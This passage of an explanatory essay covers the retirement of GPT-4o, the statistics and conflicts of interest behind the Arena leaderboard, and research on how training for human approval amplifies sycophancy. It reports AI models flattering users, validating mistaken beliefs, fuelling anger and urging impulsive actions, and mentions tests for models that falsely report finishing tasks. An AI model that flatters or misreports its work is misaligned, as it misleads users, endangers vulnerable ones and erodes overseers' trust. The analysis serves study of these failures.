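On one reading of these events, a small group with strong preferences was outvoted. Its members had found a model that suited them, many had paid for it, and OpenAI took it away because there were too few of them. On this view, the company considered how many people would be worse off but should also have considered how much worse off they would be.

The attachment can also be read as a reason for caution. To Vima reports that OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that GPT-4o should be retired partly because its potential for harm was difficult to contain. By February 2026 the company faced 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed another person. A victims' group had gathered 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and said that most involved GPT-4o, the model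 whose flattering update OpenAI had withdrawn in April 2025. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If that is right, a company that gave extra weight to strong preferences would favor the users it had most reason to worry about.

These cases are serious, but they do not show how risky GPT-4o was per user. It was the default for more than a year, so it would appear in most cases from that period even if it was no worse than other models. There are also reports of benefit. One user told the *Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and a former family therapist who used the model warned that removing it might lead to suicides.

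The worry about attachment also applies to only some of the people who objected. A novelist who preferred GPT-4o's prose was not in danger from it. Users have also protested the retirement of other models. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) describes users who mourned that model in November 2026 and called its replacement inferior. Part of the loss probably comes from being forced to switch models at all, and longer notice would reduce that part. Platformer had recommended at least several months' notice, except where a model risks catastrophic harm.

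If OpenAI withdrew the model for safety, the small number of users hardly matters, since a harmful model with 30% of users would be more urgent to withdraw. If it withdrew the model because of low demand, it should have reported what share of the people who could select the model did so. In its announcement, OpenAI cited low usage and better successors but not safety, so outsiders can't tell how much weight it gave to safety and to low demand.

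Some supporters have since proposed a different solution, in which OpenAI would publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that other people could run it (量子位 [QbitAI], *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, October 2026). OpenAI would not have to maintain the model for them, which would remove much of the reason for having fewer models. But the safety problem would be harder to solve, because OpenAI could no longer add safeguards to those copies or withdraw them.

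## What does a pairwise-comparison leaderboard tell a user?

A public leaderboard built on side-by-side votes shows a user which models its voters prefer on average, on the things they ask about. It separates strong models from weak ones well enough, but in late 2026 it could barely rank the strong ones. On Arena, the best-known leaderboard of this kind, the first-place model would win about 54% of votes against the tenth-place model. A model's place also depends on which version its developer entered and how many it tried first.

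Arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later went by the name LMArena.

### From a vote to a rating

Visitors compare two models' answers to a prompt and can pick the better one, declare a tie or mark both as bad. Hiding the models' names keeps brand loyalty out of the vote.

Arena compares some pairs of models much more often than others, partly because it tends to match models of similar rank, whose order takes more votes to settle. To stop the common pairs from dominating the ratings, the calculation gives each vote less weight the more often its pair appears. If model A has been compared with B 900 times and with C 100 times, each vote between A and C counts nine times as much as each vote between A and B, so the two pairs have equal weight overall. But this means a few careless votes on a rare pair can move a rating noticeably.

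Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry model to the weighted votes, which ranks models roughly as the Borda rule would, and puts the scores on the scale that chess players use:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of b − rating of a) / 400))

As with reward models, only the gap between two scores matters.

| Rating gap | Chance that the higher-rated model wins a vote |
|---|---|
| 15 | 52% |
| 50 | 57% |
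| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Each rating comes with a confidence interval, such as ±5, which reflects random variation in the votes. Halving the interval takes about four times as many votes. The interval does not account for bias in who votes, and more votes from the same people would not correct that bias.

Voters also tend to favour long answers and answers with headings, bold text and lists. In 2024 Arena introduced ratings that adjust for this by adding terms for the difference in length and formatting between the two answers. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and voters pick the longer answer 55% of the time. The wordier model would lead by 35 points in the unadjusted ratings, but the adjustment attributes that lead to length, so the models tie. This can be unfair to a model whose answers are longer because they contain something useful.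 The adjustment also covers only length and formatting, so a model can still gain votes through a friendlier tone.

### The standings in November 2026

IT Home (IT之家), a Chinese technology site, publishes a weekly summary of Arena's rankings. Its *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists these ten leaders for general text prompts in the week of 23–29 November. The last column shows the top model's chance of winning a vote against each model, calculated from their ratings.

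| Rank | Model and setting | Developer | Rating | Votes | First place wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 | 51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | Google | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1512 ±6 | 17,102 | 52% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 | 53% |
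| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1504 ±4 | 45,277 | 53% |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1503 ±3 | 84,109 | 53% |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1502 ±8 | 5,842 | 54% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1502 ±5 | 22,920 | 54% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1501 ±4 | 64,030 | 54% |

Carbon leads Argon by 7 points. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the uncertainty in that lead is about ±11, so the data do not show which model is better. Carbon's 15-point lead over Neon, with an uncertainty of about ±13, is probably real, but it means Carbon would win only about 52 of every 100 votes between them.

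Ranks change more than ratings do. In IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* for the previous week, Fable 5.2 was seventh and Opus 4.6 eighth. They then swapped places because Fable 5.2's rating fell by one point. In early September, IT之家 ranked Fable 5 first with 1507 points. By late November it had lost three points and five places, because stronger models had arrived.

The top spot on a leaderboard can change hands over a small difference in user preference. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 took first place on 27 September with 1509 points, Argon passed it four days later with 1525, and Carbon passed Argon on 29 October with 1528. Carbon's 19-point lead over Opus 5.5 means it would win 53 of every 100 votes between the two. All three ratings have since fallen by one to five points, as one would expect if a model that reaches the top owes part of its first score to luck.

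The type of task matters more than these gaps. Fable 5.2 ranks eighth on Arena's general text board, one place below an older model from the same company, but first on the board for building web pages. It also leads the board for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, scoring 27% on Arena's measure of net improvement against the runner-up's 19%. OpenAI has no model in the general top ten but four in the top ten for web pages. A user who wants help with a website will therefore learn more from the web page board than from the general one. The leading models are nearly tied on general prompts, possibly because they all now answer everyday questions well and voters see little difference between them.

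### Does one ranking describe all the voters?

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, by Jai Moondra and three co-authors, argues that no single ranking suits everybody. They analysed 89,193 Arena votes with a clear winner, plus 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and prompts in 116 languages. They fitted one global ranking to all the votes, then separate rankings for each language, language family and type of task, and for combinations such as coding prompts in Arabic, wherever they had at least 50 votes. This gave them 389 rankings.

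They found that 72.28% of the decisive votes cancel out, each offset by another voter's choice of the other model in the pair. The global ranking gave the actual winner at least a 70% chance of winning in only about a tenth of votes. Rankings also differed between language families. The top five models overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average, and Grok 4, third overall, came last of 52 in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa.

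Moondra and colleagues then looked for a small set of rankings that would do better. They counted a vote as covered if at least one ranking in the set had given the winning model a chance of about 65% or more. The global ranking covered 21% of votes, and a set of five rankings covered more than 96%. One such set combined the rankings for Thai, Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian questions of specialist knowledge. They concluded that most users belong to one of five "preference clusters".

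Most of these figures are weaker evidence than they look. Take the cancelled votes. If a pair splits 64 to 36, the 36 votes for the loser offset 36 of the votes for the winner, and 72% of the votes cancel. An average split of 64–36 therefore produces the whole result. As with the 60–40 splits discussed earlier, that does not show whether the voters form opposed groups. Arena's habit of matching similar models pushes the splits closer to even as well. (The paper's abstract gives the share as "nearly two-thirds", which does not match the 72.28% in its text.)

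The 21% is low partly because the models are close in rating. The ranking predicts a 65% chance of one model beating another only if it is rated about 108 points higher, and the top 15 models in the global ranking all lie within 108 points of each other. For two evenly matched models, a good forecast is 50%, which would cover no votes under this test.

The 96% is high partly because a vote counts as covered if any one of the five rankings matches it. Suppose the five rankings listed the models in random order, with every pair treated as confidently ordered. Each would have a 50% chance of placing the winner of a vote above the loser, so all five would be wrong only once in 32 votes, and together they would cover 97%. The 96% is therefore about what chance would produce and cannot show that voters fall into five groups.

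Another problem with the separate language rankings is that fifty votes spread over 52 models give each model only about two appearances. There are then more scores to estimate than votes to estimate them from, so the fit can match nearly every vote, including the accidental ones, and nothing limits the score of a model that happened to win both its contests. Moondra and colleagues report that ratings spread out about a hundred times as far within language groups as they do globally, which they interpret as agreement among speakers of a language. But the global ratings span 277 points, and if the span were a hundred times that, the weakest model would practically never win a vote. Such a wide spread more plausibly reflects too little data than the preferences of any language community.

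They do compare the language groups with random groups of votes, whose ratings spread out much less. That would answer the objection if the random groups were as small as the language groups. They also give an example of the difficulty. On Italian creative-writing prompts, Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI's o3 beat an Amazon model. Nobody compared a model from the first pair with one from the second, yet the fit still ranked all four.

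Moondra and colleagues scored the rankings on the same votes they had used to fit them. A better test would fit each ranking to half of a group's votes and check whether it predicts the other half better than the global ranking does. Arena's data also do not identify voters, so a group might look unanimous because one person cast most of its votes.

The paper also understates the gaps between models. It says that the first and fiftieth models on Arena's website in May 2026, 50 points apart, would split votes 53 to 47, but the standard formula gives 57 to 43. It states that a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, or 91%, yet its conversion table lists 73%.

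Moondra and colleagues also propose choosing several models instead of several rankings. They looked for a set of six in which most voters would like at least one model as much as the answer they had picked. The six models one method chose, which included DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, covered 61.1% of votes. The six another method chose covered 39.3%, and the top six in the global ranking covered 20.9%.

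These percentages cannot all have been calculated the same way. DeepSeek-R1 alone covers 29.5% of votes in the first list. It is also sixth in the global list, so that list should cover at least 29.5%, but the table gives 20.9%. Each voter compared only two models, so the researchers had to infer what the voter would think of the other 50 from the fitted rankings, and the three lists apparently use different sets of rankings. The claim that the chosen six cover twice as many votes therefore does not rest on a fair comparison. Six varied models may still well serve people better than six similar ones, and three of the global top six are versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

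Language very likely does matter. A model that writes clumsy Arabic will lose among Arabic speakers, whatever their tastes, so votes from Arabic prompts are more useful to someone who writes in Arabic, if there are enough of them. If voters form stable groups, that would also be a reason to build leaderboards that represent each group, but Arena's public votes cannot show how many groups there are.

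Users can learn more about their own preferences by comparing models themselves than from any leaderboard. The 54–46 split between first and tenth place is an average, so individual users could have strong preferences or none. Ten blind comparisons on their own questions would help to show users whether they have a strong preference. Someone with no preference would pick the same model at least nine times out of ten only about 2% of the time. A person who prefers one model 54% of the time would need about 600 comparisons to have an even chance of detecting that preference. For that person the choice of model hardly matters, and price is a better guide. Developers pay $10 per million output tokens (small pieces of text) for Carbon and $40 for Fable 5.2.

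### Testing many versions in private

Even when votes are honest, developers can also distort the rankings by choosing which models to enter. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of two million Arena contests involving 243 models from 42 providers, mostly between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions on Arena under false names and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

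If a company tests 27 versions of a model and publishes only the highest score, luck tends to inflate that score, even if the versions are all equally good. If each score has an interval of ±10, the published one will be about 10 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues also found that companies received unequal amounts of data. Contests involving OpenAI's models made up an estimated 20.4% of the total and Google's 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. On some days Arena showed models from OpenAI or Google in up to 34% of contests, ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. A company whose models appear in more contests gets more prompts and votes, which it can use for training. In an experiment, increasing Arena data from zero to 70% of a model's training mix raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style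 questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired. Almost two-thirds of those it dropped without notice were open models. Retiring models affects the ratings of those that can still be compared only through opponents they share. If an old model leaves and voters then ask harder questions, its rating is based on easier questions than its successors' ratings are.

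Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters models on Arena, and they say the study grew out of their frustration with how rarely Arena showed one of Cohere's models. This gave them an interest in the outcome, which they disclosed.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It says that LMArena's rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test models under them, and that LMArena had tested nine such models for Cohere in 2025. It also says that LMArena shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Finally, it objects that the ArenaHard experiment used an AI judge and 500 fixed questions, so the doubled win rate is not direct evidence about ratings from human voters. That objection is fair, but the experiment still suggests that Arena data help a model with Arena-style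 questions.

LMArena and its critics also disagree less than they seem to about the share of open models. LMArena put the share at 40.9% and attributed a figure of 8.8% to its critics, but the lower figure counts only fully open-source models. When Singh and colleagues include models with downloadable weights, their total is 38.6%.

The main disagreement is over how much private testing helps. LMArena says that a simulation showing a gain of more than 100 points used an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. It estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes and shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. Simple arithmetic supports the 11-point figure when the versions are equally good. But the board is so crowded that 11 points would have lifted the tenth model in November 2026 into a tie for third.

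The bias also takes time to fade. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 votes from after release. If the 3,000 earlier votes stay in the calculation, 2,000 new ones would reduce an 11-point advantage to between 6 and 7 points, and the company has usually made its announcement by then.

Private testing has another effect, which new votes cannot remove. If the 27 versions really differ, the company will find the one that Arena's voters like best, and that version will keep its high rating however many people vote. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good test should help developers find their best model. Whether that model is also best for other people depends on how similar their needs are to those of Arena's voters. In a comparison described earlier, Arena votes and ratings from a broader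 panel ranked the same models quite differently.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena rating of 1417, which put the model in second place. The rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

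The votes that Moondra and colleagues analysed include both versions of Maverick. The experimental version came ninth of 52 with 1074 points on their scale. The released version was not in the top 15, so it had fewer than 1036 points. With that gap, the experimental version would win at least 55% of votes against it. Anyone who chose Maverick because of its rank got a model that voters liked less than the ranked one. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena had no guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one developers could buy.

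A milder form of this mismatch is still common. Most entries on the November 2026 board carry a label such as "High", "xHigh" or "Max", which indicates how much effort the model puts into an answer. Fable 5.2 appears at "Max" on the general board and "xHigh" on the one for web pages. A person who types a question into a chatbot may get a lower setting, and they can't judge the quality of those answers from the higher setting's rating.

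### How few votes can change the order

When two models are almost evenly matched, one rating point corresponds to about 0.14 percentage points of win rate. Fable 5.2 had 5,842 votes in late November, so turning eight of its losses into wins would have raised its rating by about a point and brought it level with Opus 4.6. Deleting 17 of its losses would have had the same effect.

In *Dropping just a handful of preferences can change top large language model rankings* (2025), which Moondra and colleagues cite, Jenny Huang and three co-authors search systematically for such votes and show that removing well under 5% of all votes can reorder the top models. They choose the votes whose removal changes the ranking most, and removing the same number at random would usually change it much less. We should expect this result when models are nearly tied, as the confidence intervals already indicate,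 so it is mainly a problem for people who read the ranks and ignore the intervals.

Manipulating a leaderboard would not take many dishonest voters. Two papers at ICML 2025 studied deliberate manipulation of leaderboards like Arena, and Arena's founders co-wrote one of them. Anonymity is the main protection, because voters who don't know which model wrote an answer can't favour it on purpose. That protection weakens if someone can recognise a model in other ways. Operators can limit the damage by making automated voting difficult and looking for unusual voting patterns, but they have to avoid excluding real people with unusual tastes.

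A few votes could move a model several places in the crowded middle of the top ten, but they could not lift a weak model to the top. For a model that has won about half of its 5,842 votes, a 100-point gain would take more than 800 changed votes, and a campaign of that size should be much easier to notice.

### Arena's business and what has changed

Arena is free for visitors, and its paying customers include the companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, which gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on its users' votes. Developers can also pay to test unreleased models on Arena's users, according to Sacra, a research site for investors. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Arena was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. The chief executive acknowledged that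 this income depends on how much customers use the service and does not recur automatically, as subscriptions would.

SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reported that the company's value had tripled to $1.7 billion in the seven months to January 2026. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported a valuation of $3.1 billion in October. It also reported annualised revenue of $30 million in January, less than a third of the June figure.

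Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the borrowers they rate pay them. Nothing in these reports suggests that a customer can buy a better rank. But a company that earns more when developers run more private tests has little reason to limit them. Singh and colleagues had recommended publicly capping private tests, perhaps at three versions at a time for each developer, and permanently publishing every score, but Arena has instead turned private testing into a large business.

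It has partly addressed some other criticisms. It promised to mark retired models clearly and to explain how it retires them. New models must now collect a minimum number of votes before they formally enter the rankings. In September 2026, IT之家 noted that the eighth-placed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, still had a "preliminary" score.

Arena has also begun to use signals from the task itself in its agent leaderboard, such as whether the user confirms that the task succeeded, how often the user has to correct the model, and whether the model makes up tool results. Sacra reports more than 160,000 such tasks in one week. These signals are better evidence than a quick vote of whether the model did the job, but they still depend on users noticing failures.

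In October 2026 Arena added a ranking for alignment, meaning whether models behave as people intend. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), the ranking checks whether a model takes actions nobody asked for, attributes statements to the wrong source or falsely reports that it has finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first results, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Seven weeks later, none of voters' ten favorite models for general text came from OpenAI.

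## Why does selecting for approval favour models that flatter?

People are a little more likely to approve of an answer that takes their side, and a company that selects for approval can turn this small bias into a large one. Raters' choices pass the bias to the reward model, and training then amplifies it. An A/B test scored on approval doesn't filter it out, because the test users share the same bias. The result is usually called *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Several studies from 2026 also found a good deal of sycophancy in models that had not yet had any preference training, so selecting for approval is not its only cause.

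### How training enlarges a small lean

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that antibiotics will cure their cold. Before preference training, the model agrees in 20% of its replies and corrects the user in the rest. When raters see one reply of each kind, 55% prefer the one that agrees. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives agreeing replies a score 0.2 higher than correcting ones. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(β × 0.2), where a larger β again means a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model.

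| β | Replies that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 (no preference training) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves a general version of this for prompts in which the user is wrong. If p is the share of agreeing replies before training, the share changes by

p × (1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) / M_all

where each M is the average of exp(β × score) over the agreeing replies, the correcting replies or all replies. Sycophancy therefore grows exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct. Under weak training pressure, this just means that agreeing replies have the higher average score. The formula also explains why a model that is sure of its facts is fairly safe. If it starts by agreeing in one reply in a thousand, it still agrees in fewer than 1% at β = 10.

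Strong optimization pressure can increase sycophancy even when the reward model prefers corrections on average, because training weights replies exponentially by score, which favours the highest-scoring ones. For example, if every correction scores 0, while 95% of agreeing replies score −0.5 and the other 5%, perhaps the most charming ones, score 2, agreeing replies average −0.375. When the pressure, β, is 1, training lowers agreement from 20% to 19%, but at β = 3 it raises agreement to 84%, which a developer who compared only average scores would not anticipate.

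### Which votes teach agreement

Only votes between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can create the gap in scores. For each such pair, the paper calculates the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of raters who prefer agreement to raters who prefer correction, and averages it over all pairs. If the average is positive and the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes, the reward model will favour agreement. The average can be negative even when agreeing replies win most of the votes. Suppose the agreeing reply gets 56% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% in the tenth, where the user's mistake is dangerous. Agreeing replies then win 51% of all votes, but the average log-odds is slightly negative, so the reward model slightly favours correction.

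Selecting for approval favours models that agree with their users, whatever their opinions. A dataset with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users can still teach a model to agree with both.

Raters may favour agreement because it feels kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shared mistakes should matter most when people rate answers to their own prompts, so *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that this kind of feedback produces more sycophantic models. The paper did not test the conjecture, which would apply to thumbs-up buttons and Arena, which both collect this kind of feedback.

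The paper tested how often real reward models favour agreement. The researchers added a user's wrong belief to each of a set of factual questions, then had a language model write 64 replies endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it. Public reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the correcting replies a higher one on most of them. The language model wrote these replies under instructions to agree or to correct, so its spontaneous replies might score differently.

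The next experiment tested whether the scores predict behaviour. In *best-of-N* selection, a model writes N replies and the system sends the one with the highest score. As N grows, the winner nearly always comes from the top few per cent of replies by score, so the effect on sycophancy depends on how common agreement is among those replies. As the scores predicted, sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others.

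### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI built this update from several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said in May 2025 that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI called the candidate HH internally, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. HH did well on offline tests and then won the A/B test described earlier. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

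In both accounts, OpenAI followed the favourable numbers despite a warning, but the accounts differ on how clear that warning was. OpenAI writes that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If this is right, the company had a more specific warning than its own account suggests.

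OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints began at once. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI also found that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

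That previous version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman had by then described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI restored it anyway because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. A model only slightly more flattering than its predecessor can look normal beside it, so flattery could build up over a series of A/B tests against the latest default.

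OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

People liked HH in the test but mocked it on release, probably partly because the two reactions came from different people. Those who complain on social media are not a random sample of users, and someone who enjoys a compliment has little reason to post about it. Flattery may also become less pleasant with repetition. Users may enjoy being called insightful once, but by the tenth time they may notice that they get the same compliment whatever they write. OpenAI said then that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

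The episode is good evidence that an A/B test on approval can pass a sycophantic model. It is weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff who investigated blamed the weight that training gave to exchanges users had liked. An A/B test was unlikely to catch that error, since it measured the same kind of approval from the same kind of people. The test could even make the error worse. The versions tested had all scored well on intelligence and safety, so they probably differed more in how much users enjoyed them. Picking the most popular version is another case of best-of-N selection, applied to whole models.

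### How much do preference datasets favour agreement?

A user who is right deserves to hear it, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count only *inappropriate agreement*, in which a model endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. Their AI grader first judges whether the user's claim is valid, then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched human judgements about 92% of the time.

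They applied it to 41,783 examples from three datasets: Anthropic's HH, Chatbot Arena and Meta's Community Alignment. The last column of the table leaves out pairs in which both replies were equally agreeable.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | More agreeable reply wins, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
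| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference weak and find that it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, as these gaps for different kinds of claim show.

| User's claim | HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
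| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

They conclude that these figures weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because people generally like agreement. That seems right for HH and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, however, the gap was larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, and it rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones. Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so its results fit the conjecture that people favour agreement most when the belief is their own. The datasets differ in many other ways, including who took part and what they talked about, so the comparison is not conclusive.

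I would also not take much comfort from the word "weak". A 59–41 split is wider than the 55–45 split in the antibiotics example, which was enough to raise agreement from 20% to 65%. More importantly, Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model may learn to agree even when the user is wrong. A dataset full of valid claims rewards agreement for good reasons, but the model may still learn from it that agreement is good in general. They audited the votes without training a model on them, so they cannot say how often this happens.

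The study comes from Meta, which also created Community Alignment, the dataset that leaned least towards agreement. But the ranking held up with two other AI graders.

### Sycophancy before preference training

If approval were the main cause, models should become sycophantic when developers train them on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this in three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. *Supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, comes between the initial training on text and the preference stage.

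The tests measured whether each model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, agreed with the user's stated opinions, and flattered people who asked for personal advice. After supervised fine-tuning, every score was already at least 92% of its level after the preference stage. That stage raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, which rose from 82% to 94% in a final stage that rewards answers a computer can check rather than approval.

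Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, suggest that researchers have been using "sycophancy" to describe two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of five models on multiple-choice questions. When a question came with a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even models that had completed only their initial training moved towards B, and they moved further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Models learn this deference from ordinary text, in which experts are often right.

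Preference training does not consistently make models more likely to cave in when a user challenges their answer. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models that had only been through initial training mostly kept their answers. The released versions gave up more than half of their low-confidence correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. This behaviour had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and the preference stage then reduced it in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 2.

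Even with these results, approval may still be indirectly responsible for some flattery. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, larger commercial models wrote many of the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, and people's preferences had shaped those models. A small model may therefore pick up flattery that a larger one learned through training on approval. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) supports this idea. It finds that a version of OLMo 3 became sycophantic at the preference stage, and that the trait can pass from a teacher model through examples unrelated to agreement. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect on sycophancy, though the same filtering worked well against other unwanted behaviours.

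Together, the studies make it unlikely that preference training is the only source of sycophancy, at least in small open models. They are a weaker defence of choosing models by approval. If the candidates differ in how much they flatter, whatever the cause, and users prefer the more flattering ones, an A/B test will select those models.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Sycophancy has outlasted many other problems with language models. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that two researchers, including Owen Queen of Stanford, collected 50 widely cited quirks of language models and repeated the original prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared, after 16 months on average. Three had become stronger, including sycophancy.

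However, models differ widely. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 of them, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 3,300 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. It averaged 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when they seemed open to it. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate in all 14 models, by an average of seven percentage points, which is a reason to be careful with memory features.

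*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten models on personal and workplace conflicts. Doubao Seed 1.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.1 were among the more sycophantic, while GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 scored lower. These rankings may not hold for consumer apps. Researchers often test models through the developer interface, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that companies commonly tune their apps for warmth and rapport.

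The wide range shows that a company can build a capable model that rarely gives in on this kind of test. How much a model flatters depends heavily on what its developer decides to measure and correct.

### Why a fairer count does not help

Suppose 100 users each describe a quarrel to two models. One model always takes the user's side, and the other says when the user was wrong. If all 100 prefer the first model, every rule that respects unanimity must choose it, including the Borda rule, the Copeland rule and maximal lotteries. Counting each person once, balancing the sample by country or removing duplicate answers would not change the result, because every group has the same preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* reaches a similar conclusion about reward models, describing sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure to model them.

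Asking more people makes matters worse, because a large group cancels out independent errors but not a shared bias. In the earlier drug-dose example, a majority of 11 raters did better than any one of them because each was right 70% of the time. If flattery lowers each rater's chance to 45%, a majority of 11 is right only 37% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right less than once in a thousand.

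Pooling votes across users can even isolate the bias towards agreement. Suppose two flatmates fall out over the washing-up, and each asks a chatbot who was right. Each prefers the answer that blames the other. Their votes on who was right cancel out, but both votes favour an answer that agrees with the user. A reward model trained on a million such votes would mostly learn to reward agreement.

A fairer count helps when only some people want flattery. Suppose the heaviest users enjoy it and most others find it tiresome. A company that counts messages may choose the flattering model where a company that counts people would not, as with the chattier model in an earlier example. But if nearly everyone leans toward flattery, the company has to change what it asks people, or add evidence that does not depend on their approval.

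### Training models to push back

The correction that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes leaves the votes alone and subtracts a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a user's mistake. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is

log(M_agree / M_correct) / β

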